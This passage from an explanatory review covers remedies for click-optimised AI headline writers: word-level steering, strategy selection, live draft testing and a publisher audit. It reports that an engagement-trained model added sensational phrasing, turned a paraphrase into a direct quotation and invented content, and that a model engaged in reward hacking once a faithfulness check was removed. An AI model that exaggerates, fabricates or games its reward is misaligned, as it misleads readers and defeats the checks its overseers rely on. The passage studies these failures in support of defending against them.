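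Training does not protect goals that the formula leaves out. In the study, the engagement-only model added a "startling revelation" and a "chilling message" to an article about coronavirus tests for US senators, while the two-goal model wrote more mildly of a "stark divide". The engagement-only model also presented a reporter's paraphrase of a historian as a direct quotation. Cheng and colleagues checked 983 generated articles by hand and found signs of invented or unfaithful content in 3% of them.

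### Steering each word

The remedies so far change the model's training. Aperstein and colleagues leave the model as it is and steer it while it writes. At each step, two small classifiers score every likely next word together with the headline so far. One estimates how much it looks like clickbait, and the other looks for features that attract readers, such as a question or an emotional angle. The score of each word becomes

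$$\log p_{\text{model}} + \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,S_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,S_{\text{clickbait}}$$

An editor can change the two weights, λ_pos and λ_neg, without retraining anything. To make the classifiers work on unfinished headlines, the researchers trained them on every possible beginning of each example headline.

The adjustment is fairly weak when λ_neg is 1, as in their examples. If "shocking" brings the clickbait score to 0.9 and "new" brings it to 0.2, the adjustment only halves the odds of "shocking" against "new". Undoing a 110-fold rise from click training would require a λ_neg of nearly 7, and a weight that high might also distort ordinary headlines.

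The training examples are a bigger problem. The researchers took neutral headlines from the news agency Reuters and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as clickbait, using tactics such as exaggeration or a curiosity gap. The clickbait classifier separated the originals from the rewrites almost perfectly, but both differ from real headlines that are lively and fair. The second classifier learned which features make a headline attractive from the same clickbait, since the data contained no examples that used them with restraint. It therefore steers the model towards the clickbait tactics that the first classifier penalises.

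In one published example, the neutral headline was about the defence company Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait brake off, the system wrote a question about what was behind the $450 million investment. With the brake on, it wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the amount and adds an insinuation. Aperstein and colleagues give five such examples and no test with readers, so the method is still only a promising design.

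### Choosing among strategies the old system already used

PolicyLift, which Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, also leaves the writing model unchanged, but it learns from past results. It first sorts old texts into a few groups, each representing a strategy. It looks for groups that help predict success and occur across many kinds of article. It then predicts which group will do best for a new article, considering only groups that the writing model already uses often enough for such articles. Finally, the writing model writes headlines until it produces one from the chosen group.

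This strictly limits drift. If PolicyLift can choose only groups that the old system uses at least 10% of the time, no headline can become more than 10 times as likely as before. "Shocking" could rise from 0.7% to 7% at most, however many tests it had won. But the system has to write some extra headlines, since finding one from a 10% group takes ten attempts on average.

Schweisthal and colleagues prove that if the new choice of groups is better on average, the finished texts are also better on average, because headlines within each group keep their old proportions. The proof assumes that the records include every confounder, and it does not account for the cap on the number of attempts used in practice.

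The evidence on headlines is thin. GPT-5.4 mini wrote headlines for real articles, and a formula simulated the readers. PolicyLift improved the average reward by 0.048, but a version that sorted headlines into random groups improved it by 0.040, a difference well within the margin of error. In a second test, on personalised texts about films and also with simulated users, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.10 to 0.24, while the version with random groups raised it by only 0.01.

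PolicyLift can't create a better strategy, and it doesn't pick the best headline within a group. If the old system already wrote clickbait, some of its groups will consist of clickbait, and those groups may have won the most clicks.

### Many drafts, chosen by live clicks

The largest live test of a headline system with explicit safeguards comes from the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a feed with more than 100 million daily users. A language model writes several headlines for each item, and another program chooses which one each user sees.

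The writing model first learns by imitation to produce a varied list of headlines. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for predicted clicks, for facts that match the content, for differing from the original headline, and for variety within the list. New headlines are tested on the live feed, where those that get more clicks receive more traffic. After enough results come in, another model chooses a headline for each user from data such as age, education and recent interests.

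| System | Click-through rate compared with original headlines |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | −1.50% |
| Imitation, with selection by live clicks | +1.37% |
| Reinforcement learning, with selection by live clicks | +2.28% |
| Full system, with a choice for each user | +2.57% |

Imitating high-click headlines made results worse. Most of the improvement came from live selection, which added 2.87 percentage points to the imitation model. Reinforcement learning added another 0.91 points and the individual choice 0.29. So a publisher with a modest budget might benefit from testing several drafts before it trains anything on clicks.

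Time spent reading rose by 0.87%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the headlines weren't just clickbait. The increase is encouraging, but clicks rose by more, so if the figure is for total reading time, each click brought about 2% less reading than before.

Their offline tests measured the effect of each safeguard. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better for repetition, which they measured among the drafts for a single item.

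| Version | Predicted clicks | Faithfulness | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 9.16 | 75.7 | 18.0 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.2 | 9.9 |
| No faithfulness check | 12.79 | 47.3 | 12.7 |
| No variety bonus | 11.29 | 79.3 | 19.7 |

When the faithfulness check was removed, predicted clicks rose but faithfulness fell sharply, a result Chen and colleagues call reward hacking. Removing the variety bonus doubled repetition but left the headlines faithful, so a publisher needs both safeguards.

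Each also has gaps. A headline can pass the faithfulness check and still withhold the one fact the reader wants. The variety bonus depends on how many characters all the drafts share, so a single odd draft could make a set of near-copies look varied. It also compares only drafts for the same item, so the same phrase could still appear throughout the feed.

*Beyond Quality* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, DIVER, for advertisements on Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social network. Its reward is the average of five scores, for variety, faithfulness, predicted clicks, the number of headlines and correct formatting. It writes 30 headlines per advertisement, and each user sees the one closest to their profile. In a live test, DIVER raised the click-through rate by 1.4% and the platform's measure of value to advertisers by 4.0%. A simpler system, based on imitation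 and more random drafts, raised them by 0.7% and 2.2%. Neither DIVER's results nor Baidu's include a margin of error.

Removing the faithfulness score from DIVER lowered a similar measure only from 76.7 to 75.1. The drop may have been small because predicted clicks made up only a fifth of DIVER's reward, so making things up could raise the reward less.

Encouraging a model to vary its style doesn't guarantee that it will avoid clickbait. DIVER's reward favours lists that cover many of 16 styles, some of which involve exaggeration, so a model can earn points by exaggerating occasionally. In *PushGen* (2025), a system for video notifications, asking for particular styles raised the share of practical openings from 1.8% to 9%, but also nearly doubled the share of suspenseful ones, from 6% to 11.8%.

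### A short audit

Whichever remedy a publisher chooses, it can check the result in an afternoon, except for the last step. The reference model and the trained model first write headlines for the same 2,000 articles at the same temperature. For each word and two-word phrase, the publisher then calculates the share of each model's headlines that contain it, and sorts the list by how much that share rose from the reference model to the trained one. A word that goes from 14 headlines to 40 has probably become more common, since luck alone would do this to fewer than one such word in 1,000. But the headlines may contain several thousand different words, so some could rise this much by luck, and it is worth checking the top of the list on fresh articles.

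The publisher can use the same counts to detect a shrinking vocabulary by comparing the two groups of words on Sudhir's slides, the five most common words and those outside the top 500.

Next, an editor should take the words whose use rose most and read the headlines that contain them alongside the articles. A rise in "Batman" may only mean that the model now names the subject of the story, but "shocking" should not become more common in headlines about libraries and bus timetables. Word counts miss invented facts and exaggeration spread over many adjectives, so the editor should also read 100 random headlines without knowing which model wrote them. Even if 100 headlines from the trained model contain no false claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

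These checks should stay out of training. If engineers penalize the listed suspicious words, the next model will avoid them whether or not its headlines have improved, and the editor will need a new list.

The last step is to test an outcome beyond the click, which takes longer. A subscription newspaper could track renewals, as *Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) does in its study of partisan and balanced news at a European newspaper. A quicker option is to split readers randomly between the two models and survey those who finish an article. About 300 answers per group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who call the headline fair.
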